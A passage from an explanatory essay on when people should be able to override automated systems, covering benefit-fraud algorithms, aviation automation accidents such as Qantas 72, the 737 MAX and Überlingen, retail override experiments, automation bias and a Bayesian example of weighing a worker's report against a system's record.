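| MiDAS | Apparently not | An automatic finding of fraud | Federal lawsuit and class action | Nearly 4 years to the end of the review, 10 to the settlement |
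| Arkansas formula | No | A number of hours from a formula they couldn't see | One legal aid office received many complaints | Under a year to the first admitted mistake, 3 to the formula's replacement |
| Samagra Vedika | Yes, to match records | Somebody else's car, job or property | One petition for all cancelled cards | About 6 years to the order for a recheck |

The longest delay involved ordinary accounting software, so machine learning doesn't explain the delays. In all four cases the public body acted first and left the person to prove the computer wrong. That person usually had the least access to the evidence. A sub-postmaster could count her cash but couldn't inspect Fujitsu's code, and Telangana refused to release Samagra Vedika's code even to journalists who formally requested it.

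Some burden on the individual is reasonable. Branches lose money to theft, and some people claim benefits they aren't entitled to, so an agency that accepted every denial would pay out a lot by mistake. But the agency can usually check much more easily than the individual can. In Bismillah Bee's case, an official could have looked up the car's registered owner in minutes, while she needed a charity's help to do it. In Telangana, the Supreme Court had ordered the state to verify all the cards, but the recheck seems to have left some of that work to families too, because the published results count applications.

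Handling complaints one at a time also hides the evidence that would support them. Suppose theft and honest mistakes cause unexplained shortfalls in 100 of 10,000 branches a year, and a software fault adds another 100. An investigator with one file sees a shortfall and a person who denies taking the money, just as before the fault. Someone who counts all the files sees 200 cases instead of the usual 100, give or take about 10, and can tell that something has changed and that about half of the people under suspicion did nothing wrong. Many sub-postmasters have said the Post Office told them nobody else was having problems, which kept them from making this argument.

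The pattern was easier to see in Arkansas because the change affected thousands of people within months, most knew exactly how many hours they had lost, and many called the same lawyers. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 participants faced cuts. His team held workshops, broadcast them online and gave the cases to journalists, and he credits the media attention with forcing the state to fix the coding errors. He may overstate his own campaign's role, but the first mistake came out far sooner than in the other three cases.

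Correcting a single case can make the wider fault harder to find. Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016, which ended his part in the federal lawsuit, and Jacobs's son dropped her appeal so that the suit could continue. In the later Arkansas case, the state argued that the plaintiffs no longer had a claim because it had restored their benefits. The appeal court rejected this because the state reassessed people every year and could do the same thing again. In another Arkansas case, a court order protected only the seven people who had sued from further cuts under the formula, and everyone else remained subject to it for 15 more months. When the state appealed that order, the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled that the seven did not have to complete individual appeals before going to court, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Without that ruling, each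 of them would have had to contest their own hours before a court could consider the rule used to set them.

These public bodies could have found their mistakes without waiting for complaints. If Michigan had picked 50 of its unreviewed fraud findings at random and had an experienced employee check them, about 46 would have been wrong, given the 93% error rate. Even at Telangana's 7.5% error rate, a sample of 50 would contain at least one wrongful cancellation 98% of the time (1 − 0.925⁵⁰). Such a check takes a few days of work and includes people who never appeal. But it works only if the employee looks at evidence from outside the system, such as the claimant's own documents or a visit to the house. Comparing the computer's finding with the computer's record would have confirmed nearly all of these mistakes.

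## What happens when a machine acts within seconds and the operator cannot stop it?

Bismillah Bee went without rations for more than seven years because of a wrong match. A pilot may have only seconds to respond to a similar mistake by an aircraft's computer, so an override helps only if it works at once and the pilot already knows how to use it. Independent investigators have reconstructed several such emergencies almost second by second. On Qantas Flight 72 and two Boeing 737 MAX flights, software acted on false sensor data and the pilots couldn't stop it in time. Over Überlingen in Germany, the collision-avoidance system gave the correct instruction, but one crew followed the air traffic controller instead, and 71 people died. None of these systems used machine learning.

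### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. These units supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the captain, Sullivan, took over. Two minutes later the nose dropped without warning. Sullivan pulled his sidestick back almost as far as it would go, but nothing happened. "I was basically a passenger at that point," he told the aviation news service AIN (2017).

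Sullivan was already flying by hand, but an A330's sidestick only sends inputs to the flight computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers had pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. This angle, the angle of attack, was really about 2 degrees, but the faulty unit briefly reported 50.6.

The other two units gave correct values, so the computers had enough information to reject the false one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in *In-flight upset* (2011) why they didn't. The computers compared all three values 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 sent a value far from the middle one of the three, they did the following:

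1. They ignored the current values and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If unit 1 stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
3. If it recovered sooner, they returned to the average of units 1 and 2 after the 1.2 seconds, and accepted the first new average without comparing it with unit 3.

A single brief spike therefore did no harm. On this flight, a second spike was under way when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and treated the result, about 26 degrees, as real. As a further safeguard against sudden errors, they also limited how fast the average could change, so the false value faded slowly after the spike ended. For about 1.8 seconds, Sullivan's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

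The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Under three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, less steeply, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

The crew had little chance of preventing the second drop. They had to deal with dozens of warnings at once, many of them false, and they followed on-screen instructions to reset one of the flight computers. Shutting down the faulty air data unit would have ended the false values by correcting the input, whereas pulling the stick was an attempt to override the output. But the screen showed no instruction to shut the unit down, and it showed a fault in only one part of the unit, not in the part that supplied the angle of attack.

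Eight days later, Airbus issued a procedure for crews who saw the same fault message, according to a separate ATSB safety notice (2011). Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could no longer affect it.

The original software was designed with care, but reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment all missed the possibility of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB concluded that the software, even with the flaw, met the certification rules for an accident of this severity. To limit what the software could do near the ground, the designers had made the stall protection wait two seconds before acting below 500 feet. By then, the computers would have rejected a unit that stayed wrong.

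### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (Albright, 2019, *case study lion air 610*). Both planes were a version of the Boeing 737 whose larger engines had changed how it handled in some rare conditions. Boeing had added software called MCAS (the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down.

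The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes Indonesia's investigators, who listed this among nine contributing factors. On the Lion Air flight, a misaligned sensor showed too high an angle, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The pilots had three ways to resist MCAS. They could pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s this had also halted automatic nose-down movement of the tail, but Boeing had disabled that function for MCAS. They could press switches on the column that moved the tail back electrically, which worked, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Or they could flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor, which stopped MCAS for good but meant they had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

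A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the night before and used the cutout switches, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes. They landed safely, so an effective override existed, and critics can fairly point out that the second crew didn't use it. But the first crew had help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and nobody recorded in the maintenance log that they had needed the cutout procedure. MCAS was missing from the flight manual and training, according to a statement from the head of the Indonesian investigation in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as an ordinary problem with the tail's position. The second crew instead faced stall warnings and unreliable instruments while a system they had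 never heard of kept undoing their corrections.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots knew about MCAS, and the crew used the cutout switches. The switches worked as Boeing designed them, but by then the tail was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the force of the air made the hand wheel almost impossible to turn. The crew appear to have switched the electric motor back on to help move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

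US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, so it can't keep undoing the pilots' corrections. It also can't move the tail so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

Comparing the sensors makes a confident mistake less likely, and the other two changes keep the pilots in control if one happens. When two sensors disagree, the system can't tell which is wrong, so it is sensible for it to do nothing. MCAS can do that because a 737 flies well without it in almost all conditions, but the A330's computers can't simply switch themselves off, because the pilot's sidestick works only through them.

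### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision warning system. The TCAS units on two aircraft exchange data so that they advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews steered these aircraft themselves and were free to disobey TCAS.

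The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alarm and his main telephone line. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
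| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises "climb" just as the crew begin to descend | TCAS advises "descend", and the crew comply |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the crew are still descending | |
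| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller's plan could have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed safely overhead if it had stayed level. The TCAS plan would have worked too. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, which is a strong argument for a single rule that every crew obeys.

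That argument alone doesn't settle whether the rule should favour the controller or the machine, but several facts favour the machine. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he couldn't see that the Boeing was descending until eight seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height people can't judge whether another aircraft is slightly above or below them. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second. The BFU concluded that a pilot in this position "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

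The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. In 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had sent out training objectives under which pilots were to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. But ICAO's operating procedures left the choice of action to the pilot's best judgement. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, yet it prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. After the accident, the German broadcaster DW reported that European officials considered TCAS advice binding, while Russian officials expected their pilots to weigh both sources and decide.

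There had also been a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Japan gave an instruction that conflicted with TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow the system's advice immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. (ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS.) Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre.

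TCAS also had a weakness. It can reverse its advice if a crew does the opposite of what it recommends, but the version on these aircraft did so only when they were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Neither crew got a reversal because the two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers have since improved that logic, and the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, describes the old version as obsolete. The designers needed to plan for crews that disobeyed TCAS, even though the rule was to follow it.

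### Hard and soft limits

TCAS only advises, but flight computers can also restrict what a pilot can do. Airbus's computer-controlled airliners have hard limits, so in normal operation a pilot can't bank more than 67 degrees or stall the aircraft, however hard they pull. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. When the aircraft banks more than 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

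Hard limits help most when a pilot has to react instantly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give the steepest climb the wings can sustain. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find that climb by feel, and could pull too little, or pull too much and stall. Hard limits also protect passengers from a pilot who is confused or panicking.

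The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled out of a dive over the Pacific at about 5 g, twice what the aircraft was designed to withstand in normal service. The tail was badly damaged, but they landed. A hard limit at 2.5 g might have kept them from recovering in time. But a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive, which began when the aircraft rolled too far after an engine lost power.

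Qantas 72 strengthens the case for soft limits, because a hard limit is reliable only when its data is. The computers were enforcing a sensible rule against stalling, but they were using a false angle of attack. A soft limit might have let Sullivan override them.

Giving control back to a person is safe only if that person is ready to take it. In 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France Flight 447, another A330. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers rejected the faulty data, disconnected the autopilot and withdrew some of their protections. This is roughly what a well-calibrated system should do when its inputs become unreliable. But a startled pilot then pulled the nose up steeply, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

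Too few accidents have depended on whether the pilot or the software had final authority to show which approach is safer overall. A manufacturer's general philosophy is also a poor guide to any particular system. Boeing is known for giving pilots final authority, but its MCAS software could wear them down by acting again after every correction.

### What carries over to AI systems

Some AI systems also act faster than people can respond, such as software that blocks payments or an AI agent that runs commands on a company's servers. A person who can object only afterwards has an appeal, not an override. Sullivan's stick and the 737's switches are a reason to test such a control under realistic conditions, with a wrong system still running and alarms sounding, rather than only checking that it exists. (How to design one is a separate question.)

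The rule from Überlingen does not carry over to many other systems. Pilots follow TCAS because it does one narrow task, has better current data than they do, and gives warnings they have no time to check. The officials who refused Bismillah Bee had time to check, and she had better information than their database. Even in a fast system, following the machine makes sense only after testing has shown that it is more reliable than the person in that exact situation.

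Aviation also has protections that most organisations using AI lack. An airliner carries several sensors for each important measurement, while the shop's ordering program has only one stock count. Pilots rehearse failures in simulators, though the Tupolev's crew had never practised TCAS in one. A shop worker or benefits clerk may get no training in what to do when the software is wrong.

The largest difference may be what happens afterwards. Flight recorders stored the sensor readings, the pilots' actions and the aircraft's response, and the law required an independent body to investigate. As a result, Airbus learned of a flaw that had appeared once in 28 million flight hours and could remove it from every A330. When a benefits system wrongly refuses a claim, usually nobody has a duty to check whether the same fault has affected anyone else.

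## When people can override a system, do they improve the result?

Aircraft accidents are too rare to show whether people who override a system usually do better than the system alone. Retailers offer better evidence, because a chain makes thousands of similar decisions and can let staff overrule the software on some but not others. In one such experiment, overrides lowered profit by almost 6%, while in another, adjustments by similar staff raised it by almost 5%. Overrides help mostly when people have information the software lacks, and they tend to do harm when people act from habit, optimism or outside pressure. People also accept wrong outputs they could have rejected.

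### Two experiments with car parts

A US car-parts retailer used software to flag products for removal if they sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. The software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, weather and past sales. The chain's merchants, who decide what its stores carry, rejected more than half of the proposed removals.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer whose merchants could override its software. For each flagged part, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. In the main analysis, which covered 4,397 parts in 2,815 stores, the merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77%.

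For new parts whose sales were still growing, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, but merchants can ask the supplier how it is selling, and they said in interviews that they did this all the time. Suppliers see the demand before an independent retailer does because the owner of a car under warranty usually gets parts through a dealership. The gain on new parts held in every variant of the analysis, while the overall loss was only marginally significant in several of them.

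*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment with 24 merchants and 17,476 parts at a spare-parts chain. For some parts, merchants could change the sales forecast that an algorithm used to manage stock. For the others, the algorithm used its own forecast and nobody intervened. The merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

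Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix divides the parts into ten equal groups by their profit the year before. The top two groups account for 97% of this net gain. In two of the lower groups, the adjustments clearly reduced profit, though by small amounts. Merchants didn't limit their changes to the parts where these raised profit. They changed the forecasts of less profitable parts almost as often as those of more profitable ones (79% against 82% among established parts).

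### Is it better to correct the forecast than the decision?

The two experiments differed in more than the type of intervention, so they don't establish that input correction works and output override doesn't. That conclusion is still plausible, because a merchant who corrects a forecast leaves the rest of the calculation to the algorithm.

| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele |
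|---|---|---|
| What merchants changed | Whether stores kept a part | The sales forecast for a part |
| Which parts | Only those the software wanted to remove | Parts the chain might add to some stores and remove from others |
| What was compared | Different stores, for the same part | Different parts |
| Effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |

The choice of parts may matter most. In the earlier experiment, the merchants were judged only on parts that the software had marked as poor sellers, and every override meant keeping one, so merchants who even slightly overvalued their products would do badly. In the later experiment, the gain came from the chain's most profitable parts, and adjustments to some of the less profitable ones also lost money. If the earlier experiment had included best-sellers, its merchants might have done better.

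New parts don't explain the difference, because they made up only 3% of the later sample (521 parts). Adjustments to established parts also raised profit when those parts were in the more profitable half.

In theory, correcting a forecast and correcting the order based on it can be equivalent. Rekik et al. (2017) prove this for the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose an order before knowing the demand. Suppose a program forecasts that a shop will sell 100 sandwiches and orders 20 extra as a reserve. The manager knows that a street festival will bring another 30 customers. She can raise the forecast to 130, and the program will order 150, or leave the forecast alone and raise the order from 120 to 150.

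KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a large European grocer. Planners could correct the forecasts, but on average their changes did not improve accuracy, partly because the planners were too optimistic. The study measured accuracy, not profit, and had no randomly chosen group of forecasts that planners could not change.

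Asking people for inputs may also make them more willing to follow an algorithm. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* found, in a field experiment with a vending machine business, that workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but more willing once it used their own forecasts. Neither car-parts experiment tested input correction fairly, which would mean letting the same merchants change forecasts for some randomly chosen parts and final decisions for the others.

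### How good a correction has to be

Every adjustment adds a possible mistake of its own. Kesavan and colleagues work out when it is worth making anyway. Let *e* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *a* the merchant's adjustment, so that the error afterwards is *e* + *a*. The variance, which measures how widely the errors are scattered, is then:

var(*e* + *a*) = var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*)

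The covariance, cov(*e*, *a*), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. The adjustments reduce the variance of the errors only if the covariance is below −½ var(*a*). In the experiment, var(*a*) was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181. It was −2,065, and the variance of the errors fell by 1,768.

A simpler, invented case shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose every forecast is wrong by 10 units, half of them too high and half too low, so the average squared error is 100. A merchant changes each forecast by 10 units. A change in the right direction removes the error, but a change in the wrong direction doubles it to 20, which makes the squared error 400. She therefore has to pick the right direction more than 75% of the time to improve the forecasts. If she changes each one by only 5 units, she has to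 be right more than 62.5% of the time. A merchant who is right only slightly more than half the time will make the forecasts worse in both cases.

In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' adjustments reduced the algorithm's average squared error for new parts from 5.98 to 2.35, on the scale used to compare groups of parts. For established parts taken together, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25.

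Merchants' adjustments increased profit more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, but their forecasts for the large suppliers' parts weren't significantly more accurate. An error that leaves a store without an expensive part costs more than an equally large error on a cheap one. A company that judges overrides only by forecast accuracy, as the grocery study did, could therefore stop people from making useful changes.

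### Why people overrule the software

Some overrides correct for factors missing from the software's objective. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers regularly ordered products earlier than the system advised, moving orders from busy days to quieter ones. They apparently considered the work of handling deliveries and the extra sales that a fuller shelf might bring, both of which the system ignored.

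Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred these reasons from the kinds of products whose orders the managers moved, so the evidence is indirect. They then derived a rule from the managers' changes, which spread the work more evenly than the managers did and kept about the same amount of stock. The managers had noticed a cost that the designers left out, but a program that included this cost could account for it more consistently than they did.

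Convenience store managers seem to have made up for the limits of a very simple algorithm. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that introduced order recommendations in some of its stores, based on a moving average of past sales. Service levels, which measure how reliably a shop can meet demand from stock, rose by 2.9% without extra inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time each day on ordering. Managers often ordered popular products early or in larger amounts, saying in interviews that they expected demand to rise before the system could detect it. They tended to delay recommended orders of slow sellers for fear of overstocking.

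Li and colleagues compared stores where managers could override a basic algorithm's recommendations with stores that had no algorithm. They conclude that such an algorithm can work well if managers are free to change its recommendations. The experiment shows that the combination works, but it doesn't measure how much the overrides contributed. Measuring that would require a third group of stores where managers had to follow every recommendation.

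*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), possibly an earlier version of the same study, reports a less favorable result. Managers followed the algorithm's recommendations least when it was most precise and most when it was least precise, a pattern the talk's abstract calls a "compliance trap". Managers may feel confident when demand is steady and predictable, which is when an algorithm also does well. They rely on the algorithm when demand is erratic, although their own knowledge would be more useful then.

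Habit can also lead people to overrule good advice. In a 2008 pilot at the fashion chain Zara, software that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored it once it was in general use. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, traced this to the managers' older rule of thumb, which was to watch how quickly stock would run out. The software aimed for the most revenue, which sometimes meant selling more slowly at a higher price. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week that the stock was expected to last.

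Zara showed its managers the revenue figure that the software was designed to maximise, but this made no significant difference. It then added a reference point to compare the figure with. After both changes, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The managers could already accept good advice, but they couldn't easily see why it was good.

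Others override software because they, or the people they deal with, want a different result. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports a study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer that supplied both its own stores and independent ones. When managers overrode the software, they chose to stock less than it advised 7% of the time for the company's own stores and 37% of the time for independent stores. The independent owners were reluctant to tie up cash in parts and suspected that the software was a ploy to sell them more. Some of Amazon's managers had a similar conflict of interest, because they wanted to keep workers in their own areas.

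The managers in that study overrode the software in about 48% of decisions. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. The managers also failed to intervene in about 10% of decisions where they might have improved the result. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which decisions were right, since nobody assigned the overrides at random. The managers did better with new products, as in the 2020 experiment, and with products whose demand was volatile.

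### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

The average effect of overrides can be close to zero because good and bad ones cancel out. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, found this when it tested its managers' price changes. An algorithm sets a separate discount for each product in each country, and category managers can then lower the price further. The managers follow fashion trends closely, but they choose a single discount for all countries.

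Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments in which Zalando blocked the managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. To limit the risk to the business, the first covered only the half of the proposed discounts that the company's software expected to do worst. It involved 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days, and the category managers didn't know about it. Blocking the discounts raised prices by 30% and reduced sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. (The percentage is probably so large because these products earned very little with the managers' discounts.)

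The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every discount that managers proposed for the chosen products, whatever its expected quality. Among products that would have received a discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. When Huelden and colleagues split the discounts by expected quality, they found that blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, though by an amount that could have been due to chance.

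These managers were replacing the algorithm's final price, which is an output override, and the better half of their changes still made money. Zalando could have used the expected difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's to predict, to some extent, which changes would make money.

Outside pricing, such a filter will misjudge a correction to the data if it relies on the same data as the original decision. Software that wrongly counts twelve cartons of oat milk in the shop would predict that the worker's order for more would waste money, and would block it.

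Both experiments were also short for a business that discounts clothes partly to clear them before the season ends, so some of the products that kept their higher prices may have needed deeper discounts later. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely see but also an interest in how the company's systems appeared.

### Failing to override a wrong answer

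Managers in these shops intervened freely, sometimes too freely. In other settings, people let a wrong output stand even when the correct evidence is in front of them. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is a classic demonstration. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some had an automated aid that was usually right but occasionally missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges were always right.

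Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that it would have missed, compared with only 59% for students who had it. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. The aid's reliability had apparently led them to stop checking.

Professional experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists could see the scans themselves, so they had the information they needed to disagree.

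People often have nothing to check a language model's answer against except the explanation that comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People who read the models' standard explanations consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

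People were also worse than the models' internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both problems shrank when Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to express more doubt where those probabilities were lower. So part of people's apparent gullibility came from how the models worded their explanations. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which have long since been replaced, and newer models may hedge differently. But readers who can't look up an answer still have little besides its wording to judge it by.

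Trust can fall quickly once people see a system fail. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers made larger adjustments to poor forecasts from AI than to poor forecasts from a traditional model. Forecasters see within weeks what customers bought, so they can tell which forecasts were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had no such feedback, and people who never learn which answers were wrong have no reason to trust the system less.

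### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people who used AI did better than people working alone. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small but real loss. For example, if doctors alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly, an AI system alone 90%, and the two together 86%, the system has helped the doctors, but more patients would be diagnosed correctly if the system worked alone.

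Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than people at the task, but when people were better, the combination tended to outperform either alone. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when advice about it is wrong. The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between given options, such as classifying an image. Results were more promising in tasks where they created something, such as writing a text.

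These averages come from many different tasks, mostly with AI systems that are now old, so they can't predict how a particular clerk will do with a particular program. In many such experiments, the person and the AI also judge the same material, so the person can add skill but not new information, such as what they might learn by calling a supplier or checking the shelf.

Newer field experiments test people who do have outside information, and their results are less discouraging. At the spare-parts chain, merchants and the algorithm together earned more than the algorithm alone. At Zalando, people made no significant difference to profit overall, although choosing better among their overrides would have raised it. Neither experiment tested people working without the algorithm, so neither shows whether people and the algorithm together did better than people alone.

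### When human oversight protects a bad system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that having people check a bad system can make it harder to get rid of. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions. He concludes from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse or treat some groups more harshly.

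Green argues that the policy then causes harm itself, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The agency can also blame that person when something goes wrong, while the algorithm stays in use. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency first has to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

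In Telangana, officials formally made the final decision on ration cards, but accepting the computer's answer took much less work than rejecting it.

The main reply to Green is that people know things that testing will never put into a database. Merchants heard from suppliers about parts that had no sales history, and supermarket managers knew which days their staff were too busy to unpack a delivery. Without the power to intervene, they could not have used that knowledge. In the 2020 experiment, following the software on every new part would have given up the 23% gain.

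Green's objection and this reply can both be right, because they mostly apply to different situations. The evidence favours letting people intervene when they have relevant information from outside the system, find out later whether they were right, and have nothing to gain from a particular answer. The car-parts merchants came closest to meeting these conditions with new products, but they did badly on parts for which the software already had a long sales record.

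Green's objection is stronger when the reviewer sees only what the system shows, has a large caseload and little time, and risks trouble for disagreeing. Many of the Polish job-centre clerks were in this position. The objection is stronger still when the person who can override the system isn't the one who knows the relevant facts. A merchant knows the facts and can override the system, but a benefits official has to get the missing fact from the claimant and be willing to believe her. A second official looking at the same screen would do very little to help someone like Bismillah Bee.

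## When should a system give way to a person who disagrees with it?

A system should give way when the person is more likely to be right, or when wrongly ignoring her would do more harm than wrongly following her. Both tests depend on how reliable the system is, and an overconfident system overestimates its own reliability. It can then reject a correct report, or ignore an instruction to stop, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. This is the main argument for giving people some controls that work whatever the system calculates, although such controls do harm when the person is wrong.

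### Weighing a report against a record

Suppose an ordering program is 99% sure that a shelf holds oat milk, and a worker reports that it is empty. Workers report an empty shelf 95% of the time when it is empty and 2% of the time when it isn't. Out of 10,000 such shelves, 100 are empty, and workers report 95 of them. The other 9,900 have stock, and workers wrongly report 198 of those. So 198 of the 293 reports are wrong, and by Bayes' rule the program should still be 68% sure that the shelf holds oat milk.

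Now suppose that only 80% of the counts the program is 99% confident in are right. Then 2,000 of the 10,000 shelves are empty, and workers report 1,900 of them as empty, along with 160 of the 8,000 that have stock. Only 160 of the 2,060 reported shelves, or about 8%, have stock, so the program should accept the report. But if it still starts from 99%, it will calculate a 68% chance that the shelf has stock and keep its count. The error comes entirely from its starting confidence, since it gives the worker's report the right weight.

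A gap of this size between confidence and accuracy is realistic, because GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers showed a similar gap in Sánchez's test on financial documents.

The worker's report is 47.5 times as likely if the shelf is empty as if it isn't (0.95 / 0.02), so it multiplies the odds of an empty shelf by 47.5. After one report, an empty shelf is the more likely explanation only if the program's confidence started below about 98%. A second, independent report would lower the program's confidence from 68% to about 4%. If two workers both overlook the same pallet behind the freezer, their reports are not independent. A program that treats its count as certain, like the one in the invented shop, starts with the odds of an empty shelf at zero, and no number of reports can raise them.

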